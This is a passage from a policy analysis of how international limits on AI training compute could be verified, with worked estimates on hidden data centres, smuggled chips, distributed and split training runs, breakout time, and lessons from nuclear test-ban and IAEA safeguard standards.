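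Narrow checks also make a state's refusal more revealing. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that legitimate secrets make it hard to tell honest refusals from dishonest ones, and that an automated check that both sides can audit could remove secrecy as an excuse.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheater would refuse a check nine times in ten. If honest states refuse intrusive inspections six times in ten, a refusal raises the government's estimate to only 27 per cent, but if they refuse a nearly harmless check one time in twenty, a refusal raises it to 82 per cent. Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s was closer to the first case, although American leaders treated it more like the second.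 The argument works only if both governments agree that the check is harmless, and Daley doubts that anyone can yet show that it is.

### Secrets still worth protecting

If a rival already knows roughly how many chips a country has, hiding the total preserves little secrecy. Koopmanschap and Barten report that open research can detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a single analysis, but they think intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Agencies can also follow money, chip rentals and hiring, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes.

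Baker thinks fears about disclosing chip locations are manageable, because nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union even let each other's inspectors work physically close to secret missile and warhead designs. The comparison is more reassuring for large commercial data centres than for military ones. A nuclear power station is hard to hide, and states declared theirs to an international agency that had to keep the details confidential.

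An inventory adds more to what outsiders know when their estimates are poor. If analysts put a country's stock at between 380,000 and 420,000 chips, an exact count would correct their middle estimate by at most 5 per cent, which would change few plans. If their range were 100,000 to 700,000, an exact count might change many plans.

A list can also expose how a country got its chips. If some were smuggled, American investigators might use the serial numbers in a register like MIRI's to trace the sellers and close the route. A country that relied on smuggled chips would therefore have a reason to resist the register even if it obeyed every limit on training.

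The secrets most worth protecting are probably model weights, code, data and training methods. Unlike data centres, research leaves hardly any physical footprint, so a rival cannot learn much about methods by watching from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes protecting models, data and code central to its definition of confidentiality. It also limits its proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would keep smaller projects out of the system.

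Countries also have reason to hide how they use their chips. A satellite can show the size of a data centre but not how it divides its time between a chatbot, a weapons programme and an intelligence agency. Daley worries that monitors could learn which sites support national security, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the country could redirect its computing. Small military sites deserve more protection than large commercial ones because outsiders may not know they exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds very few methods that would suit military and intelligence work. It recommends that governments avoid placing AI facilities beside advanced military equipment, and they could adopt this policy before any agreement.

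The approximate national total is therefore one of the less valuable secrets, at least for a country that outsiders already understand well, even though a threshold check protects it better than almost anything else. A country that hid its total but let inspectors read its training code could end up worse off than one that published the total. Two governments might do better to exchange rounded totals, without addresses or serial numbers, and use yes-or-no answers only to verify what the chips did. The rounding would have to be fine enough for the compute limit being verified. A total rounded to the nearest 20,000 could omit up to 10,000 H100s, which is too few to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year but enough to reach 10^25 in about a month.

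## What cheating a threshold check would miss

A rounded national total could leave out 10,000 H100s, which is also about the size of the smallest data centre that outsiders can usually find. A state could break a limit on training runs at a smaller, undeclared site. It could also do so at declared sites by splitting one run across several places, recording it as several smaller runs, or reporting it as permitted work. How much of this a threshold check would miss depends mostly on how low the limit is.

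### Sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the chance of finding a data centre falls as it gets smaller. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling plant looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive features visible by satellite. Part of the evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

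The last column of the table shows what each site could do in a year if it contained H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | If the owner does nothing to hide it | If the owner tries to hide it | Training compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Mostly detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody could rule it out | 1.3×10^27 |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Nobody could rule it out | 1.3×10^26 |
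| 1,000 | Much harder to detect | Nobody could rule it out | 1.3×10^25 |
| 100 | No distinctive sign from outside | Nobody could rule it out | 1.3×10^24 |

To complete a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a state would need a site close to the largest size in the table. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need fewer than 1,000 H100s over the same period, which would fit in a site far too small for satellites to help find. A site on the seabed would be most visible during construction and maintenance. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes the seabed as a comparatively unlikely place to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents.

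The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less sure what a state could hide if it tried. They also don't address how the United States and China would each check that the other had searched its own territory honestly.

Knowing where to look for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in an image. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI warning that news reports and databases are less likely to mention sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. A search that starts from public sources may therefore start missing sites at 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which Clymer's program did.

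### Chips that nobody has traced

Counting chips gives a separate, rougher limit on what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million, which probably dates from the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's ownership data stop. They call the units "chips", but they are H100-equivalents. Named companies own 15.7 million of them, Chinese buyers about 1.1 million, and other owners about 3.4 million. According to Epoch AI, this last group includes smaller cloud companies, businesses and research laboratories, so most of its chips are probably not hidden.

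Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about as many from the "other" group in a single correction, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. The total is also out of date. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

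Smuggled chips probably account for part of the missing million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and smuggling that never became public. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

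If all 660,000 worked together, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days. That is unlikely, since much of the trade seems to be in small lots. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Larger flows tend to show up in official statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

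To find sites that satellites miss, inspectors would need information that a threshold check normally leaves out. Electricity companies could identify customers that use a large, steady amount of power, but they would also have to hand over records on many lawful businesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment for their records, and inspecting new buildings during construction to check for hidden rooms. These measures would reveal less than a complete register of chips, but would still give a rival a good deal of information about where a country was building.

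### One run at many sites

A facility limit applies to one site at a time. Eight sites with 10,000 H100s each would all comply with the tightest facility limit in the proposals compared earlier, yet together they could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer training methods often reduce the data exchanged between copies of a model by a factor of 500, which may allow training over ordinary internet connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind as of May 2026. It trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the strictest proposed limit of 10^24 and about a two-thousandth of the highest. The possible scale is much larger over fast, purpose-built links. Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov, who found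 it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

Rahman also modelled much larger runs over slow links. In the model, no site has more than 16 H100-equivalents, so none would have to appear on the register in MIRI's draft treaty. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second and can train for up to about two years. Dividing the work this way wastes computing:

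equivalent compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η is the share of the work that remains useful when the sites train mostly apart. χ accounts for a further loss, because a small site can hold only a small model, which the developer then has to train for longer than is ideal. For a network of 34 sites, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.63. About 2.7×10^25 operations on that network therefore produce a model that an ordinary data centre could match with about 6×10^24.

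| Intended size of run, after the loss from η | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8×10^25 FLOP, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. The model supports this for limits up to 10^26, but the table does not cover the 10^27 limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. Exceeding a limit also does not always produce a better model. Under a limit of 10^25, the network of 34 sites would exceed the limit but produce a worse model than a permitted run at one site. Under a limit of 10^24, the same network would produce a model equivalent to one trained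 with about six times the permitted compute, for $31 million. Distributed training over slow links is therefore a serious threat to the strictest limits but, on these figures, a poor way to get around the higher ones.

The losses increase steeply with scale. The network in the last row contains about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform nearly 2×10^27 FLOP in two years if they were all in one data centre. The losses grow much less if each site can be larger, as sites could be under an agreement with a less strict register. Rahman adds that χ makes modest losses look worse than they are, because developers often choose to train a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to use afterwards.

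The larger figures are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B has since performed at least as well as Rahman's model predicted, but the run in the last row is 200 times larger. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that all the sites finish each step together. Both assumptions favour the cheater.

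A network of hundreds of sites needs many purchases, buildings and technicians, and any of the people involved could report it. Rahman therefore recommends whistleblower rewards, along with a chip register that includes locations, short-notice inspections, and a rule that small clusters with a lot of memory must register even if they are slow. The memory rule would force a cheater to use about five times as many sites for an equally good model and raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half. Rahman rates whistleblowing and the chip register as highly effective against companies and other private groups. Against a state, Rahman rates none of the measures above medium, and rates whistleblowing low.

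Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would affect every household and a determined developer could get around them. Speed limits look more useful at declared sites, where inspectors can see the cables. Reducing the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the modelled cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. The limit described earlier for pods of 128 chips is ten times stricter, at one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. It would make it impractical to divide a run among inspected sites, but uninspected sites would keep their ordinary connections.

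A developer could also carry out a run in another country. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An agreement that counted only runs on American and Chinese soil would leave out nearly a fifth of that computing power. Companies already rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's computing power, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the first includes access to Western cloud services. To cover runs abroad, an agreement would have to assign each run to its developer rather than to the country where the chips are, and cloud companies in other countries would have to identify their customers.

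### One run recorded as several

Suppose a company trains a model for three months, stops, and later continues from the saved weights under another project name. If each part uses 6×10^26 FLOP, both are below a limit of 10^27 per run, but training the model has taken 1.2×10^27 in total. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. They consider this the easiest way to evade a run limit because it changes the paperwork but almost none of the technical work.

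They propose that cloud companies keep records of all large jobs and add up those that could belong together. The procedure has four steps:

- For each job, the cloud company records the customer, the chips, the start and end times, the number of operations, the speed of the connections between servers, and the data that enters and leaves.
- It marks the job as possible training if the job exceeds a cut-off for total operations, operations per second or connection speed. For the first, they suggest about a hundredth of the legal limit.
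- It adds up each customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
- A regulator inspects the customer if the sum exceeds the limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years.

In the example, both parts are far above the cut-off of 10^25 FLOP, so the rule adds them and the total triggers an inspection. A customer who kept every job below that cut-off would need more than a hundred jobs to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the test of combined speed could still catch them. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in three years takes about 26,000 H100s, so a customer who always used fewer would need more than three years. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the same test would apply to customers using about 260 H100s or more, and many more honest customers would face questions.

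The sum shows only that the jobs could belong to one model. A company might instead have trained two unrelated models of 6×10^26 each, which the run limit allows. Inspectors need to know whether the later job started from the earlier job's weights. A match between fingerprints of the earlier job's final weights and the later job's starting weights could prove a connection. If they did not match, inspectors would probably have to re-run the beginning of the later job, which requires its code and data. An agreement that counts related runs together therefore needs a history of each large model as well as the size of each job.

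The records themselves are less intrusive than this. Cloud companies already collect most of them for billing and maintenance, and could report customers under code numbers instead of names. But the same customer would need the same code at every company and in every country, so someone would have to know which customer each code stood for.

Seferis and Fist support their procedure by reasoning through possible cases, and have not tried it on real workloads. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support a leading training run, and that these companies report honestly. Honest reporting is plausible when a regulator supervises private firms. But a government that wanted to cheat might own the data centre or be able to tell the cloud company what to report, so its rival would want figures from network taps or other devices that both sides trust.

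Their treatment of distributed training is also out of date. It relies on experiments from 2024 with four sites of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters, whereas Covenant-72B is more than 70 times that size. They acknowledge that their method fails if a developer can train parts of a model almost independently and combine them later, because little or no data would then pass between the jobs. Adding up all the compute that contributed to the finished model would cover this case in theory, but verifiers would still have to learn where each part of the model came from.

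A cap on a country's total computing, such as the ten million chip-hours in the earlier cryptographic example, avoids the problem because splitting or renaming a run does not change the total. But it also limits everything else the country does with its chips, so a government with a large AI industry is unlikely to accept it.

### Training reported as permitted use

Governments that limit training would probably still allow developers to run finished models for their users. If so, a cheater could report training as ordinary use. Seferis and Fist point out that disguising the training can only add operations, since the training itself still needs the same number. A check on everything the chips did will therefore include the hidden run, but verifiers could miss it if they subtract the work that the operator calls permitted.

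Suppose the hypothetical country with 400,000 H100-equivalents reports that 280,000 of them only answer users' questions. If 5 per cent of those 280,000 are really training a model, those 14,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks but would need almost six years to reach 10^27. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, the country would have to misreport 28 per cent of the 280,000, which would be hard to reconcile with the number of users its AI services had.

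Simple totals do not reveal the smaller violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that even a breakdown of computing into training and use is too coarse to detect secret development. The A100 experiments showed that a power meter cannot reliably distinguish training from use, and synthetic training data blurs the distinction even for honest developers.

Verifiers therefore need to see some of the work itself. They can re-run a random sample of jobs in a secure facility, or place inspectors inside the company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours combining digital records, physical inspections and interviews with employees, and argues that this would make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a declared laboratory, but code, data and research plans are more valuable secrets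 than a chip count. An honest state could therefore lose more by letting verifiers check for this kind of cheating than by letting them look for a hidden building.

### How the type of limit changes the problem

The table compares two run limits with a facility limit and a ban on all training. The percentages are for the hypothetical country over one year.

| Type of cheating | Run limit of 10^27 FLOP | Run limit of 10^25 FLOP | Facility limit of 10,000 H100s | Ban on training |
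|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Needs about 79,000 H100s for a year | Needs about 800 H100s for a year | Any hidden site above the limit | Any hidden site that trains |
| Run divided among sites | Verifiers must add the sites together | The same, but much smaller sites matter | Lawful if each site is within the limit | Each part is a breach |
| Run recorded as several | Verifiers must add related jobs | The same, but much smaller jobs matter | Makes no difference | Each part is a breach |
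| Training reported as permitted use | Takes 20% of the country's computing | Takes 0.2% | Makes no difference | Any amount is a breach |

A facility limit is the simplest to check at a known site because it applies whatever the chips are doing, so false labels for the work cannot defeat it. It is also the easiest to get around lawfully, by splitting the work across several sites. Adding a high run limit would cover more cases, but verifiers would again need records that connect the sites.

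Lowering a run limit means inspectors have to consider more sites. A site needs about 7,900 H100s and roughly 10 megawatts to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. Performing 10^24 FLOP in a year takes only about 79 H100s and 0.1 megawatts, and the same estimate puts the number of data centres at 10,000 to 30,000. The estimate is probably too low. Most of these data centres do other work, but inspectors who cannot tell which ones from outside would have to treat many of them as candidates. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings also use about as much power as the smaller sites.

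The untraced chips also matter more under a low limit. In a year, a million H100-equivalents could run about 12 simultaneous hidden projects of 10^27 FLOP each, or more than 1,200 of 10^25 FLOP each.

A ban avoids some disputes that a numerical limit creates. Two estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two, so a run that appears to have used 8×10^26 FLOP may have exceeded 10^27. Under a ban, inspectors who find prohibited training don't have to measure it or decide whether two jobs belong to the same model. They still need a definition of training, and if the chips remain available for other uses, they have to check small amounts of work very closely.

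Hidden sites are harder to search for under a ban, because even a small site could be used to break it. If the ban covered fine-tuning existing models, someone could seriously violate it by running eight H100s, which fit in a single server, for a year. A limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would nearly amount to such a ban.

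## Whether cheating would be caught in time

Inspectors would have a year to find eight H100s that need a year to exceed a limit. They might have only days if a state used its entire lawful stock of chips for a forbidden run. The number of days depends on the size of that stock, which a threshold check does not reveal.

### Warning time from an unknown stock

Breakout means leaving a limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. For a training run, the shortest possible breakout time is:

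breakout time = size of the forbidden run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

The table assumes 4×10^14 useful operations per second for each H100.

| Stock of H100s | Time to finish 10^26 FLOP | Time to finish 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days | 580 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 400,000 | 7 days | 72 days |

A threshold check gives the same result in all four rows if the country has obeyed a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Its rival therefore cannot tell whether it would have two months to react or one week, and a cautious rival will plan for one week. This can hurt the country that kept its chip count secret. For example, a country with 100,000 chips would need 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, but if analysts estimate that it has between 100,000 and 700,000, a cautious rival will prepare for 41 days.

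A threshold check can also detect cheating too late, because the simplest kind raises an alarm only after a run has passed the limit. If checks are quarterly, a country with 200,000 chips could start a run of 10^26 FLOP the day after one check and finish it about eleven weeks before the next.

Warning time can shrink even while everyone complies, as in Gan's model of a pause with growing computing power. The weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models has not changed, so a government that watched only the models would miss the growing danger. For the leader to respond in time, the model requires:

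time to detect the breakout + time to restart development < time the follower needs to catch up

If the leader can restart quickly, a check that finds cheating within ten months meets this condition at the start of the pause. A year into the pause, the same check would find cheating more than a month after the follower had caught up.

### Buying warning time with less than an inventory

A country can guarantee its rival a minimum warning time by proving that its total stock of AI chips is below a ceiling. With at most 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would need at least 58 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. The hypothetical country with 400,000 could accept that ceiling and use a range proof, like the one for chip-hours, to show that it complies without revealing its exact stock. A rival that already estimated the stock at around 400,000 would learn almost nothing new from the proof.

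A ceiling is much less useful for a low limit. Guaranteeing 58 days' warning before a run of 10^26 FLOP would require a ceiling of 50,000 chips, so the country would have to give up seven-eighths of its stock. Hidden chips also shorten the warning more under a lower ceiling. With 100,000 hidden chips, the warning would fall from 58 days to 48 under the higher ceiling, but to 19 under the lower one.

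Limits on chips per site add little warning time unless inspectors also restrict the links between sites. Twenty sites with 10,000 H100s each, connected by fast links, could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 14 days. If inspectors restrict the links, a state has to lay cables or move chips to one place before it can start a large run, and cameras could record that work before the first forbidden operation.

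Monitors can also check runs in progress, which is much more useful if developers must report runs above a lower tier. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster of 200,000 H100s would pass the licensing tier of 10^25 FLOP after about a day and a half and the strict limit of 10^27 after 145 days. A daily check could therefore expose an unlicensed run more than four months before it reached the limit. Both tiers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are a thousand times lower. The same cluster would pass them within four hours, so the draft can provide warning only by keeping clusters of that size under constant control.

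Each measure has a different security cost.

| Measure | Warning it adds | What the rival learns | What verifiers must examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on total stock | A minimum breakout time | An upper bound on the stock | The total, and evidence that no chips are missing |
| Limit on chips per site | Time to link or move chips | The number of sites, and usually their addresses | Chips and wiring at every site |
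| Checks during training | Most of the length of the run | When large runs start and stop | Current readings or records from the chips |

Checks during training give the most warning before a long run ends, but they reveal a laboratory's schedule and produce more false alarms. In the earlier twelve-site example, moving from monthly to weekly checks would raise the chance of at least one false alarm a year from 76 to 99.8 per cent. Unless verifiers could resolve alarms quickly, investigating the false ones would use up the extra warning time.

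### Three inspections or seven

No practical combination of these measures would catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious events.

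According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three as spying. A misunderstanding also made the dispute worse, because Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

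In February, CIA director John McCone recorded the American reasoning in a memo published as the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told him to expect 40 to 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, of which intelligence might explain up to half. Official policy still called for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be acceptable.

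As a rough illustration, suppose 25 suspicious events remained and inspectors chose among them at random. The last column assumes six secret tests because, according to McCone's memo, it would have taken six to eight to turn an experimental fusion bomb into a weapon of limited effectiveness.

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a single secret test | Chance of finding at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
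| 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

These figures assume that an inspection always recognises a test. They leave out tests too small to register. Foster estimated that these could be up to one kiloton in granite and 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a softer rock. Real inspectors would also have picked the most suspicious events first.

Seven inspections look much more likely than three to catch a series of tests, but neither number would reliably catch a single test. Foster accepted this, and thought the Soviet Union could get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not a meaningful series. McCone heard the same estimates and worried that the treaty would stop American weapons development without guaranteeing that Soviet development had stopped.

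Soviet negotiators exploited the changes in the American inspection quota. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko argues that the earlier quota had no foundation, since Washington had already cut it in half. The two sides never agreed on a number. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections, and the treaty they signed in August left underground tests legal. A compromise on five inspections probably would not have saved the full ban, because the two sides also disagreed about monitoring stations and how inspections would work.

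Daley uses this dispute to introduce an argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, that whether monitoring is adequate is a political judgement. Measurements can establish what instruments are likely to miss and what evasion would require, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, opponents of a test ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. This was true, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about whether a state could dig the cavity and keep it secret. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and the consequences of discovery.

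The Nixon and Reagan administrations drew opposite conclusions about the later 150-kiloton limit from much the same measurement error, which supports Gallagher's view. But even a political standard has to be consistent with the measurements, and no government could reasonably claim that three random inspections would reliably expose a single test.

Governments may also want monitoring for different purposes. Gan's example values cooperation at 2.5 for each country, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If monitors catch a breakout in time with probability p, the race follows. Cheating stops being attractive when:

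p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

In this example, cheating becomes unprofitable once p, the chance of catching it in time, reaches about 32 per cent. A country that cheated anyway would succeed two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 5 per cent would take almost eight times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for even twice as much. The values are invented, but in general a government that wants to make cheating unprofitable can accept far weaker monitoring than one that must be nearly certain of catching it.

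### A worked standard from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has turned this kind of judgement into numbers that inspectors can use. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Inspectors also need to know how quickly a state could use the material. The IAEA estimates how long it would take to make it into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the process. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection should take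 about as long as this conversion, although detection may take longer in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material.

The traditional detection goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Even this well-established standard allows some late detection, because inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still discover missing plutonium metal about three weeks after a state had turned it into bomb parts.

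The IAEA plans for both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a longer period. An AI agreement would face both patterns, since a state could put all its chips on a forbidden run for a few weeks or a small share of them for a year. Frequent checks help detect abrupt diversion, while detecting protracted diversion requires precise accounts.

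The next table translates the nuclear standard into one for AI. The values in the last column are illustrative.

| Nuclear standard | What an AI agreement would specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The smallest forbidden run that would matter | 10^27 FLOP |
| Conversion time | The time to finish that run with the largest permitted stock | 58 days with 500,000 H100-equivalents |
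| Detection time | The longest acceptable delay before monitors find it | 20 days |
| Detection probability | The chance of finding it within that delay | 90% |

The parties would also have to agree on which chips count and how to add up the computing power used in a run split among several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips out of their analysis, but 100 high-end gaming chips have as much computing power as 33 H100s, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A standard meant to detect misuse of a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to cover gaming chips too.

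The size of a dangerous training run changes over time, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which stays roughly constant. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run a third of the size would be dangerous after one year, and the 58 days of warning would fall to 19. Without a fixed ceiling, the stock might also grow 2.5-fold in that year, about as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024. The warning would then fall to less than eight days. An AI standard would therefore need scheduled revisions, probably more than one a year.

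Nuclear inspectors have also had more time to recover from failures. Baker found that the IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in every known case others discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. Spies and defectors usually have years to expose such a programme, but they would have very little time to expose a two-week training run.

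### How much a short lead matters

A detection time of 20 days might be too slow or needlessly strict, depending on how quickly a secret lead becomes an advantage that the other side cannot undo.

The case that a short lead could be decisive rests on AI systems taking over AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, according to an August 2026 report by the think tank IFP. In the most worrying scenarios, AI abilities could then jump every week, or even every day, by as much as hacking ability did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A state with a two-month lead could be dozens of such jumps ahead. Monitors would have to stop the training run before it finished, because the resulting model could immediately begin work on a successor.

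IFP also says that automated research may do no more than sustain the current rate of progress if good training data runs short or if skill at problems with checkable answers does not carry over to messier work. In August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests acceleration, although loss is an incomplete measure of capability.

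A state that cheats can also overtake its rival and then lose the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and passes the level at which the leader paused. But the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance in cyberattacks.

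Between equal rivals, how long an agreement can last depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. With Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs, an agreement can last about 12 months if a lead must be 12 months long to be decisive, and under six months if nine months is enough. If six months is enough, the agreement cannot start, because neither country would pay for the monitoring it requires.

Daley also argues that the leading country has little reason to accept monitoring, however fast it works, if its lead would bring a lasting monopoly. An agreement to warn each other is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. The governments most willing to sign may therefore be those that can tolerate slower detection.

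### What a government could do with the warning

Detecting a forbidden run is useful only if the response takes effect before the run does its damage. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and gradually increasing penalties, starting with measures such as closer inspection or suspending market access.

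Preparation matters because every part of the response uses up time. If there were 58 days of warning, and it took 20 days to detect a run and 30 to investigate it and decide on a response, eight days would be left to act. That could be enough time to cut power to the site, if someone had the means to do it, but not to build a competing model.

In Gan's model, the threat that the other country will restart its own AI development deters cheating. The longest sustainable pause falls from 18.9 months to 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to 10.9 if it takes two. The threat must also be believable. The scenario behind the model assumes much higher risks of catastrophe, including an 80 per cent chance if there is a race. With those risks, Gan finds that the leader would rather let the other side cheat than join the race, and more monitoring does not help because the cheater expects no response.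 The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

Trade restrictions are another source of pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get China to accept a mutual slowdown. They propose the threat as a way to reach an agreement, but it could also help enforce one. A government could prepare the restrictions in advance and impose them on the day a violation was confirmed. They would do little to stop a training run on chips China already had, since 200,000 H100s could finish 10^26 FLOP in two weeks without new imports. Trade restrictions are therefore better suited to deterring a breakout, or to slowing one that takes many months.

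The United States could also gain time by staying further ahead. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and better protection against the theft of models. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Slowing its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9. But Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a lasting American lead. If China had as much computing power as the United States and remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring a breakout would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.
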